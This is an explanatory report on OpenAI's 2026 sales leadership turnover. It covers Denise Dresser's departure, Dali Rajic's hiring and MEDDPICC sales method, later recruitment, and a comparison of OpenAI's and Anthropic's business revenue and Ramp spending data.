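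The turnover below Dresser suggests that the problem was wider than one executive. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June after five months, and Voss, the head of sales for the Americas, resigned in August, also after five months. Voss had been chief revenue officer of Slack and was returning to Salesforce, so loyalty to Dresser may have played a part. But Zoph had left before Brockman took over sales. Dresser had also been in her job for less than a year, and all three departures came within about ten weeks.

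### The other departures of 2026

Dresser was one of many senior people to leave OpenAI between April and August, though the number depends on who counts as senior. The Next Web called her the tenth senior departure since April. Forlini counted only the company's most senior posts and described Dresser's replacement as the fifth such shake-up in a year. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, also included the leaders of important projects and counted at least 11 departures by 13 July. Adding Lightcap, Dresser and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, brings that total to at least 14.

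The better-known departures, by the month in which they took place or became public, were:

| Month | Who left | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Bill Peebles | Sora, the video generator |
| April | Kevin Weil | OpenAI for Science |
| April | Srinivas Narayanan | Technology for business applications |
| April | Kate Rouch | Marketing |
| June | Barret Zoph | Enterprise sales |
| July | Fidji Simo | Products and business |
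| July | Johannes Heidecke | Safety systems |
| July | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal | AI safety |
| August | Chloé Bakalar | Ethics |
| August | Brad Lightcap | Special projects |
| August | Denise Dresser | Revenue |
| August | Kaylin Voss | Sales in the Americas |

智东西 reported the exits of Heidecke, Achiam and Simo a month before Dresser's, although Axios placed Heidecke's and Achiam's in the same week as hers. Bakalar's exit became public that week, when the Financial Times reported that she had already left.

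The departures also had different causes. Peebles and Weil had led work on video and science, two of the areas that OpenAI cut back to concentrate on products for businesses, according to 智东西. Simo and Rouch gave up their posts for health reasons. Lightcap wanted to start something new. Several others had worked on safety or ethics, where OpenAI was reorganising its teams and sales results were irrelevant. The claim that OpenAI was clearing out weak leaders therefore cannot be true of everyone on the list, and Dresser's inclusion does little to explain why she left.

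Hinchliffe (2026), in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, noted that OpenAI had recruited four prominent women, Simo, Friar, Rouch and Dresser, over about two years as it built up its commercial side. Once Dresser's exit was public, only Friar was still in her original role. Two-thirds of the organisation had at one time reported to Simo, so the change removed women from some of the company's most important decisions. Hinchliffe added that men had succeeded all three who left.

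Hinchliffe argued that, with so few women at the top of large AI companies, each departure makes a noticeable difference, but did not claim that Dresser lost her job because she was a woman. Two of the three, Simo and Rouch, had left for health reasons, which the company could not control, and men such as Lightcap were leaving too. Women were also rising one level down, including Jiao, whom Brockman had just promoted. Four people are too few to show that OpenAI treated women differently.

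OpenAI acknowledged to Forlini that it had changed leaders often, but said that this was normal for a fast-growing company and that it had a strong bench of senior people. Brockman made the same argument on CNBC, saying that OpenAI was "so much in the spotlight" that every departure attracted scrutiny it would not get elsewhere.

Brockman was surely right about the attention, since few companies would make international news by losing a head of sales after eight months. Executives also commonly change before an IPO, as Field's sources agreed. But those sources found it unusual for so many senior people to leave in so short a time, and OpenAI offered no comparison with other companies to answer them. The departures continued after Dresser's. By 1 September the head of OpenAI's data centres had also left, after the company had divided most of his job among three other executives, according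 to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

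## Dali Rajic and the rebuilding of the sales organisation

Dali Rajic started as OpenAI's chief revenue officer on Monday 24 August 2026. He was 53 and had held senior sales or operating jobs at three software companies since 2012. Forlini reported that Dresser had been one of OpenAI's main public speakers on business AI, but that Rajic seldom gives speeches and has no account on X.

### AppDynamics, Zscaler and Wiz

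AppDynamics co-founder Jyoti Bansal hired Rajic in 2012 to lead the company's sales. AppDynamics software monitors a business's applications and helps engineers find out why one is slow or failing. Rajic rose to chief revenue officer and helped pitch the company to investors before an IPO planned for January 2017. Cisco agreed to buy AppDynamics for $3.7 billion just before the shares were due to start trading, and the deal required Rajic to stay for two years.

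In 2019 Rajic joined Zscaler, which sells cloud-based security software, as chief revenue officer and president of go-to-market. He later became its chief operating officer. In 2024 he moved to Wiz as president and chief operating officer. Wiz's software looks for security weaknesses in companies' cloud systems. Google bought Wiz for $32 billion, its largest acquisition, and The Next Web reported that the deal closed in March 2026.

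Rajic's record suits a company preparing for an IPO, although he has not led sales through one. He helped AppDynamics prepare for a listing that never happened, Zscaler was already public when he joined, and Google bought Wiz. But he spent about five years at Zscaler, where public investors could compare each quarter's results with the company's forecast.

It is hard to tell how much Rajic contributed to the three companies' success, just as it is hard to tell how much Dresser contributed to OpenAI's July results. Most of the people who praised him to Forlini were friends or former colleagues. Bansal, for example, said that if OpenAI was behind in selling to businesses, "he is definitely the guy". A source with ties to Anthropic, who had less reason to flatter OpenAI, called hiring him a "coup".

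Josh Kushner, an OpenAI investor, introduced Rajic to the company, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites, and Brockman then decided to hire him. Neither account dates the introduction, so it is unclear how long before Dresser's exit the search began. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission*, wrote that Forlini's sources suggest OpenAI decided to let Dresser go. That supports the report that Brockman told her on a call that her time at the company was ending, although these sources are also unnamed.

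### Why security experience mattered

OpenAI wanted to sell more security products. Its main security programme, Daybreak, offers businesses models that help prevent hacks and breaches. OpenAI expanded the programme into several levels of access three days before announcing Rajic's appointment. Brockman said that Rajic's background mattered more as companies worked out how to use models that were better at hacking while protecting themselves from the risks, according to 凤凰网.

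His experience also applies to products outside security. An agent needs access to a customer's code, files and internal systems, so the customer's security team can delay or block the purchase. Rajic had spent seven years selling to such teams and would know what they ask, such as where the data goes and who can see it.

A security product usually has to satisfy both the engineers, who test it and can reject it, and a senior executive, who approves the spending but may never use it. Much the same is true of coding agents, and Anthropic had done especially well with the engineers.

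Security companies also have to justify spending whose benefit is hard to see, because when their products work, no breach happens. OpenAI faced a similar problem. It said its next phase depended on proving that each dollar customers spent on AI measurably affected their business.

This experience has limits, however, because Rajic's earlier companies did not sell access to AI models. A customer who pays for that access by usage can move much of its spending to a competitor within days of a new release.

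### The MEDDPICC method

Rajic's former colleagues told Forlini that he treats selling as mainly a science. He follows a method called MEDDPICC, which Dick Dunkel, Jack Napoli and John McMahon created in 1996 at PTC, a Boston software company. Rajic worked with McMahon at BMC Software in the early 2010s, and one source called him McMahon's protégé. Shardul Shah of the investment firm Index Ventures compared the group's influence on software sales to that of the "PayPal mafia", the former PayPal employees who later started or funded many other companies. Sales leaders at MongoDB and Datadog come from the same tradition.

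The name is an acronym for eight things a salesperson should find out about a possible deal. The answers help a manager judge whether the deal is real and when it will close.

Take an invented example. On 12 October, an OpenAI salesperson is trying to sell a coding agent to a bank with 2,000 software engineers. The contract would be worth $6 million a year. The bank's head of software development loves the product, so the salesperson records an 80% chance of a signature by 31 December. The manager adds 80% of $6 million, or $4.8 million, to the quarter's forecast. Then the manager asks for all eight answers:

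| Element | What the salesperson has to find out | Answer at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | What measurable gain will the customer get? | About $20 million a year in engineers' time |
| Economic buyer | Who can approve the money? | The chief information officer, whom the salesperson has never met |
| Decision criteria | What must the product do to win? | Keep code in the bank's approved cloud, log every change and stay under a monthly spending cap |
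| Decision process | Which steps lead to a choice? | A security review, then an investment committee on 10 December |
| Paper process | What has to happen before anyone can sign? | Eight weeks of work by lawyers, data protection staff and the purchasing department |
| Identify pain | What problem makes the customer act now? | A regulator wants old payments software replaced by June |
| Champion | Who inside the company will argue for the purchase? | The head of software development, who is responsible for meeting the June deadline |
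| Competition | What else could the customer do? | Give some or all of the work to Claude Code, which 300 of its engineers already use |

The metrics come from a trial in which engineers finished routine changes in 20% less time. If each engineer costs the bank $200,000 a year, all 2,000 cost $400 million. Routine changes take a quarter of their time, which costs $100 million, so a 20% reduction would save $20 million. That is more than three times the agent's price, provided the bank finds useful work for its engineers to do in the time saved.

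The agent already meets the first two decision criteria, but the standard contract has no spending cap. The salesperson can fix this by getting OpenAI to agree to one before the committee meets.

The pain and the champion are both promising. The June deadline gives the bank a reason to buy soon, and the head of software development has a personal stake in meeting it. But a champion has to do more than like the product, and this one can approve only $1 million. The seller still needs to learn whether he will arrange a meeting with the chief information officer and argue for the purchase to the committee.

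The decision and paper processes make the original forecast unworkable. If the lawyers wait for the committee's approval on 10 December, their eight weeks end on 4 February, so the bank cannot sign this quarter, even if its engineers like the agent.

Given the competition, the manager now estimates a 30% chance that OpenAI wins all the work, a 30% chance that the bank splits it equally between OpenAI and Anthropic, and a 40% chance that OpenAI gets nothing. The contract's expected value to OpenAI is $2.7 million (30% of $6 million plus 30% of $3 million).

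The salesperson can also use the answers to decide what to do next. Suppose the champion arranges the meeting and the chief information officer supports the purchase. The manager raises the chances to 40% for all the work and 40% for half, so the expected value becomes $3.6 million. The salesperson then persuades the bank's lawyers to start immediately. They would finish their eight weeks of work on 7 December, three days before the committee meets, and the bank could sign before the end of the year.

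| Stage | Forecast for this quarter | Forecast for next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| The salesperson's first estimate | $4.8 million | $0 |
| After answering the eight questions | $0 | $2.7 million |
| With the chief information officer's support | $0 | $3.6 million |
| With the lawyers starting early | $3.6 million | $0 |

The percentages are still guesses. The forecast for a single deal will be wrong whatever happens, because the bank will pay $6 million, $3 million or nothing. Over hundreds of deals, honest errors tend to cancel out unless every salesperson makes the same mistake, such as forgetting about the lawyers. Then the whole company misses its forecast. A shared checklist is most useful against that kind of error.

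MEDDPICC is less helpful after the customer signs. A bank that pays by usage could spend far more than expected if the agent works well, or far less if a competitor releases a better model. OpenAI's business revenue jumped in July after new models came out, and MEDDPICC's questions about lawyers and committees would not have helped predict that. Rajic would need good forecasts of usage as well as of signed contracts.

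### Early indicators and quick removals

Rajic's method also aims to tell within a few months which new salespeople will succeed. Signed contracts come too slowly to show this, because a large company can take six months or more to buy. Managers therefore watch "leading indicators", activities that should produce contracts later. Forlini's two examples are the number of first meetings a salesperson has set up and the number of product demonstrations given to customers.

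Suppose that one in four first meetings leads to a demonstration and one in five demonstrations leads to a contract. A salesperson who has to win four contracts a year needs 20 demonstrations and 80 first meetings, or 20 first meetings a quarter. A new hire who holds only eight in the first quarter is on course for 32 in the year, which would produce one or two contracts.

A former colleague of Rajic's told Forlini that when people fall short, "you don't hesitate, you move them out of the business." The colleague described the goal as a "highly predictable, scalable" sales machine. Removing them quickly saves the company from paying for months of poor results and lets someone else take over their customers.

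Counts of meetings and demonstrations can mislead. Salespeople under pressure may pad them by booking meetings with people who have no budget, and someone who spends six months winning over one large bank can look worse than a colleague who gives demonstrations to small firms every day. Frequent dismissals also force customers to keep getting used to new people, which was already a risk at OpenAI after so many departures.

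The colleague was describing how Rajic had worked before. Whether he has removed people this way at OpenAI is not publicly known.

### How far this differs from Dresser's approach

OpenAI wanted Rajic to build a "revenue operating system", but Dresser had already sought detailed reporting that would have served much the same purpose as MEDDPICC.

Her team's work suggests the same thing. Kaylin Voss's salespeople in the Americas tried to show customers the return on their spending, which is the same as the "metrics" element. It isn't publicly known what checklist, if any, Dresser's team used to examine its deals.

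Rajic and Dresser are both known for working intensely, and OpenAI said that Rajic would travel often to see customers, as Dresser had.

Dresser and Rajic differ most clearly in how they recruited. OpenAI had hired heavily from Salesforce, Dresser's former employer, according to 界面新闻's *OpenAI又一位销售高管将重返Salesforce* (2026). Rajic has recruited from his own network, people who already know how he works.

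Rajic started with advantages that Dresser lacked. He had one boss, who had chosen him, and a recruitment firm already at work. If OpenAI's sales forecasts become more reliable, the improvement may be partly due to these conditions and to any reporting Dresser put in place before she left.

### Chad Peets and RPT Partners

OpenAI brought in the firm RPT Partners alongside Rajic. Its managing partner, Chad Peets, is a veteran recruiter of sales leaders. He was a managing director at the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures from 2018 to 2023 and an early investor in the data company Snowflake, according to 20VC's podcast page *Chad Peets, Managing Partner @ RPT* (2024). The interview covers how Snowflake expanded its sales team and why most salespeople underperform.

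Besides finding candidates, RPT helps founders and company directors plan their sales, coordinate them with marketing and put the plans into practice, according to its website, as quoted in The Stack's *Denise Dresser, OpenAI's enterprise champion, is leaving after less than a year*. OpenAI could therefore have hired it to help design the sales organisation as well as fill the jobs. OpenAI did not publish the terms of the partnership or say how long it would last.

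### Departures to Salesforce

The rebuilding began with the loss of two sales leaders in a week. When Voss resigned to return to Salesforce, OpenAI did not name her successor or make clear whether the sales structure she was building would survive, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI loses a second sales leader in a week to Salesforce*.

On 26 August, two days after Rajic started, 界面新闻 reported that Peter Doolan was also returning to Salesforce. Doolan, a former chief customer officer at Slack, had joined OpenAI in April, where he was global head of AI transformation for the sales side. Salesforce Ben's *Why More Than 20 Employees Are Returning to Salesforce From OpenAI* put the total at more than 20.

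Twenty people would be less than 2% of a commercial organisation of about 1,200, so the number alone is not alarming. Losing two senior people within about a week is more serious, because they would have known the largest customers and the reasons behind recent decisions. Their return to Salesforce also suggests that Dresser was part of what drew Salesforce people to OpenAI, though Salesforce may just have made them good offers.

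Rajic's strict standards are a poor explanation for these two exits. Voss resigned before Rajic started, and Doolan's return to Salesforce became public so soon after Rajic started that Doolan and Salesforce had probably agreed on it earlier.

### New hires from SpaceX and Snowflake

Rajic made his first major hire on 17 September, when Brian McCarthy joined from SpaceX as vice president of worldwide sales, a new position (Forlini, 2026). McCarthy had reported to Rajic at AppDynamics in 2017 and 2018 as vice president of sales. Both men had prepared for the company's stock market listing, which was cancelled when Cisco bought AppDynamics.

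McCarthy had joined SpaceX only in August, when it acquired Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool. He ran worldwide revenue and field operations at both companies. His hiring gave OpenAI someone who had recently sold an AI coding product, which neither Dresser nor Rajic is publicly known to have done earlier in their careers. He had also led sales teams at the software companies Rubrik, ThoughtSpot and Qlik.

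OpenAI said McCarthy would help Rajic build the sales team and speed up growth, including overseas. McCarthy's job was new, so he did not replace Voss, who was responsible only for the Americas. A head of worldwide sales can manage the regional teams day to day, which should give Rajic more time for forecasting, hiring and the biggest customers. Dresser did much of the selling herself and could have benefited from a similar deputy.

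Rajic also recruited two executives from Snowflake, according to one unnamed source. Mark Fleming was its senior vice president of enterprise sales, and Jaime Patel ran enterprise sales engineering in North America. Sales engineers answer customers' technical questions and set up product trials, so Patel's experience fits OpenAI's aim of selling to engineers as well as executives. Neither had confirmed the move when Forlini reported it. Peets has a long connection with Snowflake, so he may have helped recruit them, but neither OpenAI nor Forlini's source credited him.

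### Partner sales

By November OpenAI had also hired several people to sell through other companies. Haranas (2026), in *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*, lists Rajic himself and four others:

| Name | Previous work | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Larson | Ran Google Cloud's partner network | Runs the OpenAI Partner Network |
| Brian Kane | Led global partner development at Google Cloud | Leads the team that manages joint sales with Google Cloud |
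| Ignacio Guillen | Led partner sales to commercial customers at AWS | Directs sales through partners |
| Jason Adae | Led partner sales in the UK and Ireland at AWS | Directs partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |

A partner may be a cloud provider that resells OpenAI's models or a local firm that helps businesses choose and install software. Larson described a programme that trains such firms, pays them incentives and supports them from their first talks with a customer until the product is in use. Justin Copie, who runs one of these firms, Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that executives from the big cloud companies could quickly learn how this market works.

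Kane's job is the most surprising of the four because Google's Gemini models compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI could not offer its full range through Google's cloud until Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in April.

Not all of these hires should be credited to Rajic. Haranas dates them only to "the past several months", except for that of Guillen, who announced it in October. OpenAI had already recruited the head of Google Cloud's worldwide partner programmes by June, while Dresser was in charge. Rajic seems to have continued this part of the plan largely unchanged.

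OpenAI does not appear to have announced another reorganisation of sales by early December 2026. Three months is too short to judge the new team by the contracts it has won. If a large customer takes six months to buy, a salesperson who started in September would not close a first big deal until about March 2027.

### Dresser after OpenAI

Dresser does not appear to have announced a new job by early December 2026. Unlike Voss and Doolan, she has not been publicly linked with a return to Salesforce. This is weak evidence about why she left OpenAI, since senior executives often take several months off between jobs and may have agreed not to join a competitor straight away.

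## OpenAI's and Anthropic's business sales after the change

Rajic had been at OpenAI for just over five weeks when the third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September. OpenAI told investors on a 10 November call that it had taken in about $10 billion in those three months, almost three times as much as a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

Anthropic told potential investors in October that its revenue for the same quarter was $16.8 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Its updated IPO filing of 2 November lists $16.96 billion.

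### Quarterly revenue

| Quarterly revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July to September | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from second to third quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from below OpenAI's to 1.7 times OpenAI's in the second quarter. The ratio stayed at 1.7 in the third quarter because the two companies grew at almost the same rate. The gap in dollars still widened, because Anthropic added $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue and OpenAI added about $3.3 billion.

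The two companies count cloud sales differently, but that cannot explain the whole gap. If 27% of Anthropic's revenue went to cloud providers, as Dresser's April memo implied, about $12.4 billion would remain.

OpenAI also told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Its revenue for the whole quarter, multiplied by four, is only $40 billion because it was growing so fast. The $40 billion figure is the one comparable to Anthropic's quarterly revenue multiplied by four, which is $68 billion.

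### The business share

In an interview on the day of the investor call, Friar said OpenAI's business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and consumer revenue had risen 20% (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). Businesses and consumers now each supplied half of total revenue.

These statements fit together if businesses supplied 37.5% of revenue in the second quarter:

| Quarterly revenue | April to June | July to September |
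|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Consumers | $4.2 billion | $5.0 billion |

That starting share is lower than the 45% or more that OpenAI's August figures imply for June. The share was rising, so June should be above the average for its quarter, but perhaps not by that much. "Doubled" may overstate the growth, because the annual run rate of business revenue rose from between $13.5 billion and $15 billion in June to about $25 billion in September, an increase of 67% to 85%.

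Anthropic has not published an equally recent figure for businesses' share of its revenue. If they still supplied around 80%, as reports in June suggested, they paid about $13.6 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting the cloud providers' share, as estimated by Dresser, leaves about $9 billion, still well above OpenAI's $5 billion.

OpenAI's business revenue was probably growing faster than Anthropic's, though. Even if Anthropic's consumer revenue did not grow, its business revenue could have risen by at most about 59%, while Friar reported that OpenAI's had doubled.

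Friar attributed the growth to coding and security products and to Dots, OpenAI's agent platform for businesses. She said products for small and medium-sized companies had grown more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

### What Ramp's data cover

Economists at Ramp, the corporate card and expense software company, track the same market from the customers' side by combining anonymized card and bill payments into a monthly AI Index. The index covered more than 70,000 American businesses according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, and over 85,000 by November according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

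The index's best-known measure is adoption, the share of these businesses that paid a given AI company for subscriptions or tokens during the month. The June figures below come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the July figures from 凤凰网's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), the August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and the October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026). The September row is calculated from the changes he gives for October.

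| Share of Ramp's businesses that paid | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 points |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 points |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 points |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 points |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 points |

OpenAI made its only clear gain in September, and by October Anthropic had more than recovered its lead. The table omits figures from before the summer because Ramp changed its method around June. Under the old method, Anthropic's adoption rate in April was 34.4% and OpenAI's was 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

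Adoption is a poor guide to revenue, as is OpenAI's own count of its business customers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from companies. In October the median firm in that 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm overall spent $16.32.

Ramp also misses many of the biggest buyers. Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that large enterprises tend to manage their spending through other providers, such as American Express, and that Ramp's clients lean towards technology. Ramp cannot track free use or accounts that employees pay for themselves. A company that buys Claude or GPT through Amazon pays Amazon, so Ramp may not count that money as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. These gaps matter for judging a head of sales, who spends much of their time on the customers that Ramp covers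 least.

### Astra and Fable

On 17 September Forlini reported that, according to Ramp, businesses had spent more that week on OpenAI's latest model, Astra, than on Anthropic's Fable. This compares two models, not the companies' total sales. A customer that moves its work from Fable to Opus, a cheaper Anthropic model, lowers the total for Fable but still pays Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's customers were using cheaper alternatives to its top model.

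Fable was already behind before Astra arrived. In July Ramp's clients spent about 75% as much on Fable 5 as on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 凤凰网. A government order had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable for a time, and Anthropic changed the price repeatedly after it returned on 1 July. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Kharazian thought the price and the storage rule had held Fable back, while more developers were choosing Sol on its merits. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) described the same shift on 25 August, Rajic's second day. Astra's lead in September therefore continued a trend that had started under Dresser.

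Both companies were growing slowly among Ramp's clients by October. The clients' spending on tokens rose 2.1% from September at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

Engineers still accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, but Kharazian expected much of that work to go to cheaper models. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, gained customers faster than either company. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid for its products, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

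SaaStr wrote in early November that the figures for the heaviest spenders had peaked in July, but a week later Kharazian reported that their spending had risen 9% in October, to well above the July figure Ramp had published. Ramp warns that results for such a small group are volatile, and it had already revised July's figure once.

### Prices and discounts

*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. In October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and also lowered prices by 90% to match OpenAI's Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

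Ramp calculates that the effective price its clients pay per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. At the lower price, an AI company has to process 69% more tokens to bring in the same money. Price cuts caused only part of the drop, because some employers had also made cheaper models the default for their staff. The price fell another 21% in the month before Kharazian's November update. If OpenAI's prices fell by that much in October, its customers must have used about 29% more tokens for their spending to rise 2.1%.

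Customers were therefore using far more AI without paying much more for it. Kharazian told Fortune (2026) in September that this was a "crack in the AI thesis", the assumption that businesses would keep spending more on the best models.

Large customers often negotiate a discount on these prices by committing to buy a certain amount. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, both companies give discounts, but Anthropic is strict with customers who have used up the tokens they bought, and OpenAI has taken advantage of this by offering more flexible terms.

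Suppose a company pays $9.6 million for a year's worth of tokens, a 20% discount from the list price of $12 million. Its engineers like the agent so much that they use up the tokens in eight months. At that pace, the tokens for the last four months would cost $4.8 million with the old discount, but they cost $6 million at list price. The finance department, which had already budgeted too little, now faces a higher price as well. An OpenAI salesperson who offers 20% off to move some of the work can save the company up to $1.2 million.

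Anthropic's position has some logic. A customer that runs out of tokens early has shown that its staff depend on Claude, and many such customers will pay rather than interrupt their work. Anthropic was also renting expensive computing at short notice, which made discounted usage less attractive. But customers also have an obvious opportunity to test an alternative when their tokens run out.

OpenAI can hardly afford its flexibility. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15%. Both adjusted figures leave out some costs, including $2.6 billion of stock pay in OpenAI's case (Parekh, 2026, *'Cleared for Takeoff' in AI*). But OpenAI had ordered its computing capacity years ahead, and where some of it was idle, even a customer paying a heavily discounted price was worth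 having.

A sales chief probably influences discounts more than any other part of this competition, since research and product teams largely determine how good a model is and how low its price can go. But it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's flexible terms began under Dresser or Rajic.

### Anthropic's IPO and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and closed 17% above their IPO price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It can use that money to buy more computing, which Dresser had criticised it in April for lacking. Anthropic now has to report its results every quarter, so investors will see quickly if larger discounts reduce its margin.

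OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027 and was raising private money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The delay gives Rajic more time to build a record of reliable forecasts. It also means the public will keep getting OpenAI's sales figures from interviews and unnamed sources for some months.

### How much of this was Rajic's doing

Rajic was in the job for 38 of the third quarter's 92 days. Large contracts take months to negotiate, so the big deals OpenAI signed in September almost certainly began under Dresser.

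The timing of the growth is another reason not to give Rajic much credit. OpenAI's business run rate rose 50% between the end of June and mid-August, then roughly 25%, from about $20 billion to $25 billion, in the almost equally long period between mid-August and the end of September. Growth was slower after the change of leader, although blaming Rajic for that would be as unfair as crediting him with the $10 billion quarter. Kharazian had already noticed in August, before Rajic started, that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's clients that quarter.

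A new sales chief can have some early effect, for example by approving a discount his predecessor would have refused or calling a customer who is about to sign with a competitor. But during the same weeks OpenAI had a new model, Astra, as well as lower prices and a competitor with an unpopular flagship. The surge in sales to small and medium-sized companies fits these explanations better, since they often buy without much help from a salesperson.

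Better evidence would have to come from inside OpenAI. Its managers could compare the sales forecast made at the start of each quarter with actual sales, which would test the predictability that Rajic was known for. They could also see how many customers renew their contracts and how often OpenAI wins when a buyer is also considering Claude.

Sales through Amazon will be especially hard to credit to either Dresser or Rajic. Friar said that the Azure contract had constrained OpenAI, that Anthropic's success had shown her how powerful selling through other clouds could be, and that she expected this to help OpenAI a great deal in 2027. Dresser had made the same case to her staff in April, and OpenAI's models went on general sale through AWS while she was in charge. If those sales grow as Friar expects, the growth will appear in Rajic's results.
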